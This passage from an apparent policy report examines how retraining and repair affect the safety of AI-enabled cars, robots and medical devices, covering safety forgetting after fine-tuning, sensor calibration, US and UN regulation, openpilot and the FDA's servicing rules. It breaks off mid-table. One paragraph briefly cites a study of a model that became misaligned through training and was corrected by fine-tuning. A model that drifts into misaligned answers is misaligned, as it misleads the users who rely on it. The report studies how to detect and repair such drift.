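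The results are not always so good. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data and reduced the share of worst-scoring replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples was no better, at 22.1%, and both figures were still about four times the original 5.5%.

Safety training can also protect against some kinds of harm better than others. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on safety examples raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to point out objects from 9.7% to 96.5%. The fine-tuned model refused 97.2% of requests that threatened a person, but only 64.0% of those that threatened property and 59.0% of those that threatened the robot. A firm that reported only the overall figure would hide these differences.

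A developer can write safety into the training objective as well as using examples. SafeVLA, which Chen and colleagues cite, does this for robots through constrained learning, which aims to improve task performance while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour within a limit. In the toy braking model, a rule that the score for pedestrians at night must stay above 0.5 would have stopped the multiplier from falling to 0.4. But a developer can only write such a rule if someone knows about the behaviour it is meant to preserve.

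Other methods protect a robot model's general knowledge during training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a way to stop the part of the model that produces smooth movements from altering the part that processes images and language. The image and language part learns about movement from a simpler signal instead. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes rewriting the robot's movements as ordinary descriptions, so that the new data looks more like the data the model has already been trained on.

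*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore lost language and vision abilities by merging the robot model's parameters with those of the original vision-language model. This needs no further training, so it may suit outsiders who have both sets of weights but not the original data. A repairer would still have to check whether merging also restored a particular safety behaviour.

Repair can be quick when the right data is available. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a model that had become misaligned through training. Fine-tuning it on correct health information for 35 steps reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%.

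*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that robot models forget less than these studies imply when they learn a series of tasks one after another. This need not contradict Kachaev and colleagues, who mainly compared robot models with the general models they came from. A model may lose a good deal when its developers first turn it into a robot controller, then lose little with each new task. If so, outside retraining of a finished robot may be less risky than their comparison suggests. But a model that keeps its skills at earlier tasks may still lose its ability to refuse dangerous ones.

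*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the evidence on whether general knowledge survives robot training is thin. It reports that available methods reduce the loss, but it found no study with matched budgets that restored the lost knowledge.

Manufacturers and other original developers face the same problem, since forgetting does not depend on who does the training. *ChatVLA-2* (2025) describes an attempt to preserve a robot model's earlier knowledge, but reports that some was still lost and calls some loss inevitable. A manufacturer's update can therefore remove a safety behaviour as easily as a workshop's, and a wireless update can reach every car of that model. A workshop's mistake usually affects only the cars it has worked on, unless it shares the retrained file.

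Manufacturers usually have a better chance of noticing that a change has removed safety behaviour, because they hold the original training data and the old test results, and may receive reports from thousands of devices. A manufacturer that skips its own tests doesn't have this advantage. Much of the advantage comes from materials manufacturers could share with a licensed repairer.

### From chatbots to cameras

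The findings on language models apply only partly to models that detect pedestrians or monitor patients. Both kinds of model use the same parameters for different tasks and learn by reducing errors on the examples supplied, so forgetting can happen in either. The amount of forgetting may be very different, however.

Perception models may well be more robust to fine-tuning than chatbots. Developers add most of a chatbot's refusals late in training, and Qi and colleagues suggest that this changes the model only superficially. Detecting pedestrians is one of the main things a braking model learns from the start, so a short round of fine-tuning on similar images may disturb it less. But a chatbot's failure appears as text that someone can read, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian reports nothing, and the driver may not learn of the mistake until the car fails to brake.

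None of the experiments described here involved retraining a car's pedestrian detector or a patient monitor. The closest are the robot studies and the digit classifier, which used tabletop tasks and very small images, so their percentages are not a reliable basis for predicting how many people a retrained detector would miss. These experiments are better evidence that old behaviour needs its own test after any change to a model, whoever makes the change.

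These laboratory studies report no injury caused by a device that an independent repairer had retrained, but they were not designed to find one, so they cannot show whether it has happened. Investigators could also miss such a case. If a car with a retrained model failed to brake, they would need the parameter file it was running, the original file for comparison and the camera footage.

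## Cars with driver assistance and automated driving

Independent workshops rarely, if ever, retrain a car's braking model, but they calibrate its sensors every day. A badly aimed camera can make a car brake late even if the model is unchanged.

### Calibrating a sensor after a repair

Carmakers require calibration whenever a technician replaces a sensor or removes and refits it, according to *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers. Replacing a windscreen disturbs the camera behind it. Repairing a bumper can bend the bracket of a radar behind it, and thick paint or filler can weaken the radar's signal. Suspension work can affect sensors that nobody touches, because raising one end of the car tilts the camera. Adjusting the rear wheels can also change the direction the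 car travels relative to where its body points.

For a static calibration, the technician parks the car on a level floor, checks the tyre pressures and finds the car's centreline. The technician measures from that line to place a printed target at the specified distance and height, then starts the routine with a diagnostic tool. The software locates the pattern in the camera's picture, calculates how far it is from the expected position, and stores the difference as a correction. Radar calibration often uses a metal reflector instead of a printed target.

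Dynamic calibration uses the road as the target. On a straight road, the lane markings seem to meet at a point in the distance, and its position in the image shows which way the camera faces relative to the direction of travel. The technician drives at a specified speed while the software averages this position over many frames. Worn markings, heavy rain or dense traffic can stop the calibration from finishing.

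A calibration pass message means that the software found the target or the markings and that the correction was within the allowed range. It doesn't show that the technician put the target in the right place. If the target should stand 1.5 metres directly in front of the camera but the technician sets it 2 cm too far to the left, the software treats that position as the true centre and stores an error of about 0.76 degrees, and the routine can still pass. The message also doesn't show that the new glass is free of distortion, that the camera and radar agree, or that the car will brake for a pedestrian.

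### How a small angle becomes a large error

If a camera points slightly to one side of the direction set in the software, objects appear shifted sideways. The shift equals the distance to the object multiplied by the tangent of the angle. An error of one degree shifts an object 50 metres away by 50 × 0.01746, or about 0.87 metres.

| Error in aim | Shift at 20 m | Shift at 50 m | Shift at 100 m |
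|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.17 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.35 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 2° | 0.70 m | 1.75 m | 3.49 m |

A typical American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of it has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If a sensor's aim is off by one degree, a car 50 metres ahead can appear to be touching the lane line. At 100 metres, a vehicle in the next lane can appear to be almost half inside the driver's own lane. The driver's car may then brake for a vehicle that isn't in its way, or react late to one that is.

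If a 5 cm wide camera mount on the windscreen is turned by one degree, one side sits only 0.9 mm further forward than the other.

Errors in pitch, the up-and-down angle, can distort distance estimates even more. A single-camera system can estimate a pedestrian's distance by measuring how far below the horizon their feet appear. For a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the feet of someone 50 metres away are 1.6 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tips down by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the feet appear only 1.1 degrees below the horizon. The estimated distance becomes 1.4 ÷ tan 1.1°, or about 73 metres, so a car that relied on this estimate alone would brake too late.

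Most cars have some protection against this. Many combine the camera with radar or use other cues, such as how quickly an object grows in the picture, and some correct small errors in aim while driving. The tolerable error therefore differs between models, and a workshop can't calculate it from the geometry.

### How often calibration goes wrong

The best-known evidence on faulty repairs comes from the IIHS survey. The researchers contacted more than 3,000 owners of cars with front crash prevention, blind-spot detection or visibility cameras. Nearly 500 had needed a repair to one of these features, and about half of them reported problems with the feature afterwards. The share was about two-thirds when the repair included a new windscreen and nearly three-quarters when it followed crash damage, but less than half for other repairs.

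About two-thirds of the owners with repairs said the job had included calibration, and these owners reported more problems than the rest. IIHS takes this as a sign that repairers struggle with calibration. But harder jobs are more likely to need calibration, so it may not have caused the problems.

*Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs*, the full IIHS study, found that owners reported more problems after repairs by independent workshops than by dealers, although both calibrated at similar rates. In Autobody News' *Inaugural Episode of Webinar Series Looks at IIHS’ Study of Issues Reported*, David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, blamed independents' poor access to repair information. He also said calibration instructions are often unclear and can change from year to year within one brand, which would affect dealers too.

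Zuby's explanation is plausible, since most shops in the "Closing Shop" survey lacked brand-specific calibration equipment. But some of the gap between dealers and independents may arise because they do different work. Dealers carry out recall repairs, which caused fewer problems in the IIHS survey, while many owners take broken windscreens to independent glass fitters.

The survey also depends on what owners notice. A driver will notice a false alarm, but probably won't notice a camera misaligned by half a degree until the car fails to brake. In Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist*, Alexandra Mueller, who designed the survey, calls for better tools, training and information. The article also notes that a self-reported sample of about 500 can't establish how widespread the problem is across all cars.

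Most of the surveyed owners who had repairs had received a recall notice or service bulletin about the feature, so manufacturers' own systems often need correcting. But recall figures don't fill the gap, because they cover defects in the product and leave out workshop errors, such as misaiming a camera on a sound car.

Automatic emergency braking cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by 50%, according to IIHS, so the potential safety loss is large. IIHS's affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found that Subaru and Honda systems kept almost all their benefit in cars more than five years old. Cost may tempt some customers to skip calibration. A simple windscreen replacement can cost as little as $250, but HLDI found that glass claims of $1,000 or more were much more common for cars with front crash prevention, and IIHS attributes much of the difference to calibration.

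### Modified cars and the ADAS bill

Driver-assistance sensors are hardest to calibrate when the car has been modified. In Autobody News' *Federal ADAS Bill Aims to Close the Modified Vehicle Gap* (2025), Steve Davis of the calibration firm Techmotive says many carmakers forbid calibration on vehicles with altered ride height or suspension. Modified vehicles make up an estimated 2% to 5% of his company's work. His technicians try to return the vehicle to its original height before calibrating it, and other firms turn such vehicles away. Some owners then drive with sensors that nobody has calibrated since the modification.

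Some manufacturers provide ways to adjust driver-assistance sensors on modified trucks. Toyota's procedure for the 2025 Tacoma pickup includes measurements for calibrating the radar on lifted trucks, and General Motors has offered a factory lift kit for some trucks that includes reconfiguring the camera. SEMA, the trade body for companies that sell specialist car parts, has published white papers on how much modification a few truck models tolerate. Its members profit from modification, so independent tests would be more convincing.

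Carmakers sell calibration procedures to outside workshops, so SEMA's further claim that they do not share calibration information with owners or the aftermarket is too broad. But workshops usually lack the tolerance, meaning how far a sensor can move before the system stops working properly.

In December 2025, Representative Diana Harshbarger and three co-sponsors introduced the *ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act* (H.R. 6688) in the US Congress to supply this information. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee put a much weaker version of the bill into section 221 of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which also contains the reduced federal repair provisions.

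| | H.R. 6688 as introduced | Section 221 as the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's task | Publish guidelines within 24 months | Finish a study within 18 months; may issue guidelines within two further years if they are feasible and practical |
| Systems covered | Levels 0, 1 and 2 | Level 2 only |
| Calibration procedures | After repair, part replacement or modification | After modification or customisation |
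| Tolerances | Numerical limits on movement in every direction, as well as ranges for ride height, wheels and tyres | Ranges for features such as ride height, wheels and tyres |
| Tests after calibration | Standard tests that owners and independent workshops could use, with a scale such as good, fair and poor | None required |
| Manufacturers' data | Tolerances to owners and NHTSA within 30 days of a model's release | A process for sending ranges to NHTSA, if it issues guidelines |
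| Penalties | Civil penalties for manufacturers that do not meet the guidelines | None |

The levels come from a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. Level 2 systems steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. Emergency braking that intervenes only for a moment is Level 0, so section 221 excludes it unless it is part of a Level 2 system. The section mentions only modification and customisation, not ordinary repairs, so a fitter who replaces a standard windscreen would gain nothing directly. SEMA nevertheless says the amended text will help people calibrate after a repair.

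Dropping the confirmatory test is probably the greatest loss, because the test would have checked how the car performed after calibration, which a pass message cannot do. NHTSA would still have to identify the ten most common legal modifications and assess how they affect driver assistance. That is a sensible first step, since setting a defensible limit for a lifted truck requires measurements, but guidelines might not appear until three and a half years after the bill became law, if at all.

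Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reported that the committee approved the bill 48 to 1 and said it contained new calibration standards, but Section 221 requires no such standards. In its *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), ITS America expected the House to merge the bill into a larger highway package. In July, the chair of the House transport committee said that the highway bill would not reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*).

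### The rule against disabling safety equipment

US law (49 U.S.C. 30122) forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to "knowingly make inoperative" any device or design element that a manufacturer installed in a car to meet a federal safety standard. A business may disable the device temporarily for a repair if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the car, except for testing, while the device is disabled.

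The rule's list of covered parties does not include owners. Congress defined a repair business as one that offers repairs to the public for payment, so the rule doesn't cover an owner working at home or a friend who helps for free. NHTSA has long told owners that the rule does not stop them from modifying their own vehicles, though the agency advises against weakening safety equipment. State law may still apply, and an owner whose modification injures someone can be sued.

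The rule also has gaps for professional workshops. It covers the rear-view camera and electronic stability control, which federal standards require. The standards will not require automatic emergency braking until model year 2029, according to Autobody News, so a workshop that switched it off in a customer's 2024 car would probably not breach section 30122, although it could be liable for negligence.

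The braking standard will help define what "inoperative" means for an AI system. The version NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. A workshop that knowingly loaded a model that could no longer pass the night test would struggle to argue that the system still worked. But the standard tests only certain scenes, so a retrained model could pass and still have lost some of its safety behaviour.

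Section 30122 is better suited to deliberate tampering than to careless calibration. A workshop violates it only by "knowingly" disabling equipment, so misaiming a camera by mistake is not a violation. NHTSA also reads the section as a ban on disabling equipment, not as a duty to restore equipment that a crash has already broken.

NHTSA exempts businesses that adapt cars for disabled drivers from parts of the rule, so they can remove or alter certain required equipment, for example to fit hand controls. They must identify themselves to NHTSA, label the vehicle and give the owner a record of the standards it may no longer meet. The exemption shows that US car law can permit outside modification while keeping track of who did it, though it doesn't cover retraining a braking model.

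### Openpilot

Some owners replace part of their car's driver assistance with comma.ai's openpilot, which works with more than 300 car models. The owner mounts a device with its own cameras on the windscreen and connects it to the car's internal network. The software then steers the car and, on many models, controls its speed. The driver must keep watching the road, and a camera checks that they do.

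openpilot has a separate processor that lets the driver override the system, and it also limits how sharply the car can steer. According to its developers, even the strongest steering it allows takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. The limit is meant to give an attentive driver time to react. But a centred car is only about 0.9 metres from the lane line, so it could reach the line while the driver looks away for a second.

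Openpilot can also affect safety equipment that it doesn't replace. On some car models, letting it control speed disables the factory's automatic emergency braking, and the software warns the owner about this. Section 30122 does not stop owners from making this change, but once the braking standard takes effect, a repair business that does the same to a customer's newer car could break the law.

In October 2016, before comma.ai had sold its first driver-assistance product, NHTSA ordered the company to answer questions about the safety of the $999 device. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the device and released its software, openpilot, publicly the next month. Comma.ai now sells the hardware, and owners install openpilot themselves. Section 30122 does not bind these owners, but NHTSA can still order a recall if it finds a safety defect in a company's equipment.

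In 2020 the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports rated openpilot above all the carmakers' systems it compared, partly for how well it kept drivers attentive. But the rating was based on test drives, not crash rates, and many owners run altered versions. Some people try to defeat driver monitoring, both in openpilot and in carmakers' systems. In 2018 NHTSA told a company to stop selling an accessory that suppressed reminders to hold the steering wheel.

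European countries can hold the owner responsible more directly. In Germany, a car can lose its operating permit if someone changes it in a way likely to endanger other road users. An owner who installs uncertified steering software there may no longer be able to use the car legally, even if no workshop was involved.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, manufacturers need regulatory approval before selling a new type of car. Two United Nations rules from 2020 extend this approval to software. The EU has applied them to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this system because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

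Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a system for finding and managing threats throughout a vehicle's life, including after production, and to show that it has protected each type of car against them. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The listed threats include false messages on the car's internal network and misuse of the diagnostic port. Manufacturers often respond by authenticating messages, so that a device without the right key cannot command the steering. This can block openpilot or an independent workshop's calibration tool as well as an attacker.

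But Regulation 155 expressly leaves in place national and regional laws on access to vehicles and their data, and it does not require manufacturers to exclude independent repairers. This is consistent with the European ruling against FCA's gateway conditions in the Carglass case.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. Before releasing one, the manufacturer must identify which cars it suits and assess whether it could affect any approved function, or any other system needed for safe driving. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority that granted it. The manufacturer must also keep records of the software versions before and after the change, protect the update from tampering, and tell the owner what the update does. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

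If a wireless update needs skilled work to complete it, such as recalibrating a sensor, the regulation allows the update to proceed only when a person with that skill is present or in control of the process. The regulation does not require that person to work for the manufacturer.

Regulation 156 also provides for an identification number, linked to the approved software, that a workshop or inspector can read through the diagnostic port. They can use it to detect that a car has the wrong version. To confirm that nobody has altered the file itself, an inspector would also need something like the fingerprints that the manufacturer keeps in its records.

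Both regulations place their duties on the manufacturer. An independent workshop can install the manufacturer's approved update, but neither regulation provides a way for the workshop to submit a braking model it has retrained. The duty to look for effects on other functions is still valuable, as long as the manufacturer's tests cover the behaviour at risk.

### Who services driverless fleets

Driverless taxis usually belong to fleets whose operator also controls the driving software. Waymo, the largest American operator, develops its own. When one of its cars hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024, Waymo recalled all 672 vehicles in its fleet and updated them at its own depots, so the repair did not depend on owners finding a workshop or independent repairers getting access to the driving model.

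Outside companies maintain automated cars under contract. Moove maintains Waymo's cars in Phoenix, and Avis Budget Group agreed in 2025 to do the same in Dallas. The operator can choose which jobs a contractor does, train its technicians and inspect the results. It can also end the contract, so the contractor has no right to keep servicing the cars.

The arrangement would become more contentious if one company owned the cars and another supplied the driving software. The owner might want cheaper calibration or a different repairer, while the software company could refuse to let the cars drive until its own staff had checked them. The owner could not easily do without the software company, because a driverless car may also depend on the company's maps and remote assistance. If the software company failed, its customers could be worse off than Fisker's, who could still drive their cars themselves.

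The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would leave open who may service cars with driver assistance or automated driving. The February draft *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) covers systems at Levels 3 to 5, which can perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions. Manufacturers could not sell such a system without a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, including what each sensor can do, and show that the system responds properly to pedestrians, cyclists and people in wheelchairs.

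The draft would require NHTSA to write a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. An outside company that sold a kit to make ordinary cars driverless would also need a safety case. But the duties fall on manufacturers, and the draft does not specify what happens if a fleet owner or repairer retrains the model after sale. Manufacturers would have to give NHTSA the safety case on request, but the draft gives repairers no right to see it. A workshop that fitted a slightly different sensor might therefore invalidate the safety case without knowing it.

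The draft makes it optional for a manufacturer's safety case to describe how the company tracks software and hardware changes, assesses their effect on safety before release, and reverses them if necessary. Regulation 156 requires much of this. Congress would do better to make the description compulsory, since driverless systems change through frequent updates.

The draft would also amend section 30122 to let manufacturers temporarily disable controls meant for a human driver, such as the pedals, while the automated system is driving, as long as a person can quickly regain control. The exception covers only manufacturers, so it would not give independent workshops any new freedom to alter those controls.

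States would probably keep some power to regulate servicing. The draft would stop them from banning the sale of systems that have a safety case and from imposing their own crash-reporting requirements, but it would preserve their powers over vehicle inspections, insurance and general consumer protection. A state could plausibly require an inspection after sensor work, though a court might have to decide how far that power extends.

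Investigators would learn little about bad servicing from the federal crash reports. Manufacturers would have to report when and where a crash happened, who was involved and whether the car was outside its intended operating conditions. The draft does not require them to report the software version, the date of the last calibration or the name of the firm that did it. NHTSA could add these when it wrote the detailed rule. Without them, investigators would struggle to notice that several crashes had followed work at the same depot.

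A separate proposal in the House highway bill covers driverless trucks. ITS America's summary lists a safety case and a commercial driving licence for remote assistants, but no qualifications for mechanics. In Washington, DC, a revised bill would let independent contractors who repair or maintain driverless vehicles organise and bargain collectively, as Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. Bargaining rights could improve their pay and conditions, but the operator would still decide which of them could work on the software.

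## Medical devices and hospital technicians

Hospitals often employ their own repair staff, who look after equipment from many manufacturers. The FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018) distinguishes three groups that service medical devices: manufacturers, hospitals' own engineers and technicians, and outside firms known as independent service organisations. According to AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade body, many manufacturers also service their competitors' products, and some hire outside firms to service their own.

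The exact number of firms that service medical devices in the United States is unknown, but the FDA estimated that there were between 16,520 and 20,830. It searched a commercial database for repair companies and found 4,791. It then compared the results with a list of 130 servicers it had identified separately, and the search had found only 34 of them, or 26%. Dividing 4,791 by that share gives about 18,300 firms, and the FDA's range allows for statistical error.

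Manufacturers must register with the FDA, run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries. The agency believes it could regulate anyone who services devices, but it has generally chosen not to regulate firms that only do servicing. It kept to this policy when it issued new guidance in May 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024). Hospitals have other overseers, including the federal Medicare agency and the Joint Commission, which accredits them. The FDA does regulate remanufacturing, however, so a firm needs to know where servicing ends and remanufacturing begins.

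### Where servicing ends

*Remanufacturing of Medical Devices Final Guidance* (Wilder, 2024), a set of FDA slides, explains how a technician should decide whether a change counts as remanufacturing. The technician starts with the device's intended use. Making a single-use device reusable, or using a device on a different part of the body, is a significant change and therefore remanufacturing. Changing the sterilisation method, cleaning instructions, control mechanism, operating principle or type of energy is most likely remanufacturing too.

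If the job changes none of these and involves a part or material, the technician works through a flowchart with three main questions:

- Does the job add, remove or change anything that touches body tissue, directly or indirectly?
- Does it add or remove a part, or change a part's dimensions or performance?
- Does it create or alter a risk, or change the device's performance or safety specifications?

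Each time the answer to one of the three questions is yes, the technician asks whether the device's performance or safety specifications have changed significantly. If they have, the job is likely remanufacturing. If not, the technician goes on to the next question. A job that raises no significant change on any of the three is likely servicing. A change is significant if testing and a risk assessment show that it takes the device outside the manufacturer's specifications, introduces a new risk, or significantly modifies an existing one. Technicians should also consider the combined effect of several small changes and record their reasoning.

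Wilder gives the example of an endoscope, a camera for looking inside the body, with a cracked lens. The technician glues in a lens from a better model by the same manufacturer, using the manufacturer's own glue. The lens material is the same, but the focal length and other optical properties differ, so the answer to the second question is yes. The repair is probably remanufacturing if the new optics significantly change the picture, even for the better. This makes sense for a device with AI, because a model trained to spot growths in the old lens's pictures may do worse with sharper pictures that don't resemble its training data.

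The flowchart does not apply to software. Instead, the FDA lists software activities that are likely not remanufacturing. Applied to a device that contains a trained model, the list gives roughly these results:

| Work on the device | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running hardware diagnostics or collecting logs | Servicing | On the FDA's list |
| Reinstalling the manufacturer's model after a storage fault | Servicing | Restores the original specifications |
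| Returning to an earlier version of the software | Servicing | On the list, though the old version may have known security flaws |
| Installing the manufacturer's update | Servicing | The manufacturer authorised it |
| Installing a security patch that the hospital wrote | Probably remanufacturing, if it significantly changes the device | The list covers only security updates that the manufacturer authorised |
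| Retraining the model on local patients | Probably remanufacturing | Can significantly change performance or introduce new risks |

A hospital technician can therefore do a lot of work on an AI device without being classed as a manufacturer, as long as the original manufacturer supplies the files and passwords, which the guidance does not require it to do. The temporary copyright exemption for device repair lets the technician bypass a digital lock but does not change the regulatory status of the work.

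Some software jobs are still hard to classify as servicing or remanufacturing. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on remanufacturing vs servicing* notes that the guidance gives only three examples of software remanufacturing. Changing a monitor's alarm threshold is one difficult case. A nurse who adjusts the threshold within the range in the manual is using the monitor as designed, but a technician who edits a hidden file to move the same threshold beyond that range has probably changed a safety specification.

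### The 2018 study and its two readings

In 2017 Congress required the FDA to report on the safety of device servicing, and manufacturers and repair campaigners have since cited its findings in support of opposing positions. The FDA searched its database of adverse-event reports from March 1992 to June 2017 for those that mentioned a repair by a third party. It found 4,301, of which 40 involved deaths, 294 serious injuries and 3,791 malfunctions. The other 176 fitted none of these categories.

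Only three of the death reports contained enough information for the FDA to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to the death. One engineer was killed while working on a CT scanner and another while working on an MRI scanner. The third death occurred after someone incorrectly reinstalled a rail for lifting patients. In a fourth case, the camera of an imaging system fell on a patient and killed them, but the FDA counted this as remanufacturing rather than servicing. Nobody had obtained clearance for the altered system.

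Other evidence was also limited. The FDA's literature search returned 502 articles. Only one addressed the question, and it lacked basic details such as who had done the repairs. ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, searched more than 2.1 million adverse-event reports from 2006 to 2015 and found 86 related to servicing, or 0.004%. The FDA also reviewed 40 complaints about inadequate servicing, of which 29 concerned manufacturers and ten independent firms.

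The agency concluded that it could not tell from the evidence whether servicing posed a widespread public health problem that would justify new regulation. It found that many manufacturers and third parties did high-quality work, and called third parties critical to American healthcare. It also concluded that most reports and complaints blaming bad "servicing" for harm to patients were actually about remanufacturing. That supports a legal distinction between servicing and remanufacturing, and retraining an AI system would usually fall into the riskier category, remanufacturing.

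AdvaMed's *The "Right to Repair" is Wrong for Patients*, a handout for policymakers, cites the 4,300 reports, the 40 deaths and the 294 serious injuries. These figures are correct, but the handout omits that the FDA could tie only three of the deaths to servicing and that 88% of the reports described malfunctions. It also puts the number of servicing companies at more than 21,000, which is above the FDA's range. An AdvaMed executive, Jim Jeffries, went further in an interview with Munsey for the trade magazine 24x7, attributing the adverse events to "unauthorized" repair companies, but the FDA had searched for reports involving third parties, some of which work with the manufacturer's approval.

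In the same article, Nathan Proctor of US PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, said the FDA had found "no difference in outcomes" between manufacturers and third parties. This overstates the study in the other direction. The FDA found no evidence of a difference, but its search of adverse-event reports left out repairs by manufacturers and by hospital staff, so the search could not show whether outcomes differed.

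The reports could also understate or overstate the harm from third-party repair. Independent firms have no duty to report adverse events, so AdvaMed is right that some harm may go unrecorded. But manufacturers filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports, and they compete with the firms those reports mention. AdvaMed wants third parties to register, report adverse events and run quality systems as manufacturers do. Representatives of independent firms told the FDA that full quality-system rules would cost too much and leave hospitals with fewer repairers. A duty to report would cost much less than a full quality system and would provide the evidence that both sides lack.

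The two sides also disagree about whether locks delay care. Proctor told Munsey that hospitals often wait for a manufacturer's technician while a patient needs the broken machine. AdvaMed says no credible evidence shows systemic delays. PIRG surveyed more than 100 repair professionals, and nearly 70% named missing circuit-board schematics as a common barrier to repair, but that figure does not measure how long patients waited.

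This evidence cannot show how safely third parties would maintain AI models. The data end in 2017, when few hospital devices contained one, and a search for mentions of a repair would miss a model that had become less accurate without anyone noticing.

### Intuitive Surgical's use counter

The longest legal fight over outside work on medical devices concerns a numerical limit stored in instruments for the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's robot for operating through small incisions. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and robot arms copy the movements with these instruments, called EndoWrists, which include forceps, scissors and scalpels on a joint that bends like a wrist. The dispute involves outsiders changing the limit, which Intuitive describes as a safety measure, though it does not involve an AI model.

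Each EndoWrist contains a counter, typically set to ten uses. *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Koh, 2026), an appeal ruling, says the count drops by one whenever the instrument is activated, regardless of how long or how hard the surgeon uses it. At zero the instrument stops working. Intuitive says it added the counter because of engineering limits and patient safety. However, one of its founding business plans described earning recurring revenue from "high margin" instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as the company allowed. The marketing department set the target number of uses, and Intuitive tested for safety only up to that number, so the instruments may last well beyond the limit.

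A company called Rebotix found a way to modify the circuit board and reset the counter. It tested a representative sample of instruments through 29 uses and a smaller sample through more than 50, and reported no material degradation. In 2019 it partnered with Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair business. SIS found hospital customers and inspected, cleaned and refurbished the instruments, while Rebotix reset the counters. Hospitals paid 40% less than for a new EndoWrist.

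About six hospitals used the service for about six months, and Koh records no evidence of harm to patients. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. For example, if surgeons had used 300 reset instruments without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Intuitive warned the hospitals in writing that using an EndoWrist beyond its programmed limit was a material breach of contract, and that it might stop servicing their robots. SIS then lost every customer for its service, because a hospital can do without cheap scissors but not without maintenance for a robot its surgeons rely on.

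The FDA regarded resetting the counter as remanufacturing and told firms doing it that they needed its clearance. Cleaning and sharpening an instrument restores it to its specification, but allowing 20 uses where the manufacturer validated 10 changes the specification. In September 2022 the agency cleared Iconocare Health Solutions' remanufactured version of one EndoWrist instrument, a type of curved scissors for older da Vinci models. The clearance covered only that instrument, not counter resetting in general, but it showed that an outside firm could lawfully extend a manufacturer's limit by giving the regulator evidence that the altered instrument was as safe and effective as one already on the market.

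SIS sued Intuitive in May 2021 under competition law, arguing mainly that Intuitive had engaged in tying, which means using power over one product to force customers to buy another. An expert for SIS put Intuitive's share of the US market for this kind of surgical robot above 99%. The case went to trial in January 2025. The judge decided to tell the jury that SIS had to prove four further points, including that hospitals did not generally know about the restrictions when they bought the robot, and that switching to another robot would be costly. SIS had offered no evidence on these points and conceded judgment so it could appeal.

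The federal appeals court for the western states reversed the judgment on 13 August 2026. Koh explained that the extra points apply when a manufacturer faces real competition for the original product, because informed buyers can then avoid a company that overcharges for accessories. Even a hospital that knew everything about the counter would have had almost no other robot to buy.

Intuitive also argued that outsiders could have asked for its approval, and that it had approved dozens of third-party products. SIS replied that these were things like detergents and instrument trays, and that Intuitive had approved modified EndoWrists from two firms only years later, to settle lawsuits the firms had brought. Intuitive's president testified that the company had no established process for approving outside EndoWrist repairs before November 2022. However, neither SIS nor Rebotix had answered Intuitive's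 request for clinical proof that the service was safe. The court held that a jury could reasonably find the approval process illusory, and sent the case back.

The appeals judges expressed no view on whether reset instruments are safe for patients, or on earlier decisions that had limited what Intuitive could tell the jury about FDA approval. The revived claim is worth $140 million, according to the title of Law360's *9th Circ. Revives $140M Robo-Surgery Antitrust Case*. In October 2026, Intuitive agreed to settle a separate class action by hospitals for $450 million, subject to a judge's approval, according to Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit*.

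### Approving changes to a model in advance

An AI model may need changes every few months, and a full FDA review of each one would be slow even for the manufacturer. Congress addressed this in 2022 by creating predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

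In its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for three parts. For example, a manufacturer that sells software to check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung might want to retrain it as hospitals buy new X-ray machines.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between sites | Retrain the model's parameters on images from new X-ray machines; keep the same intended use and the same software on every site |
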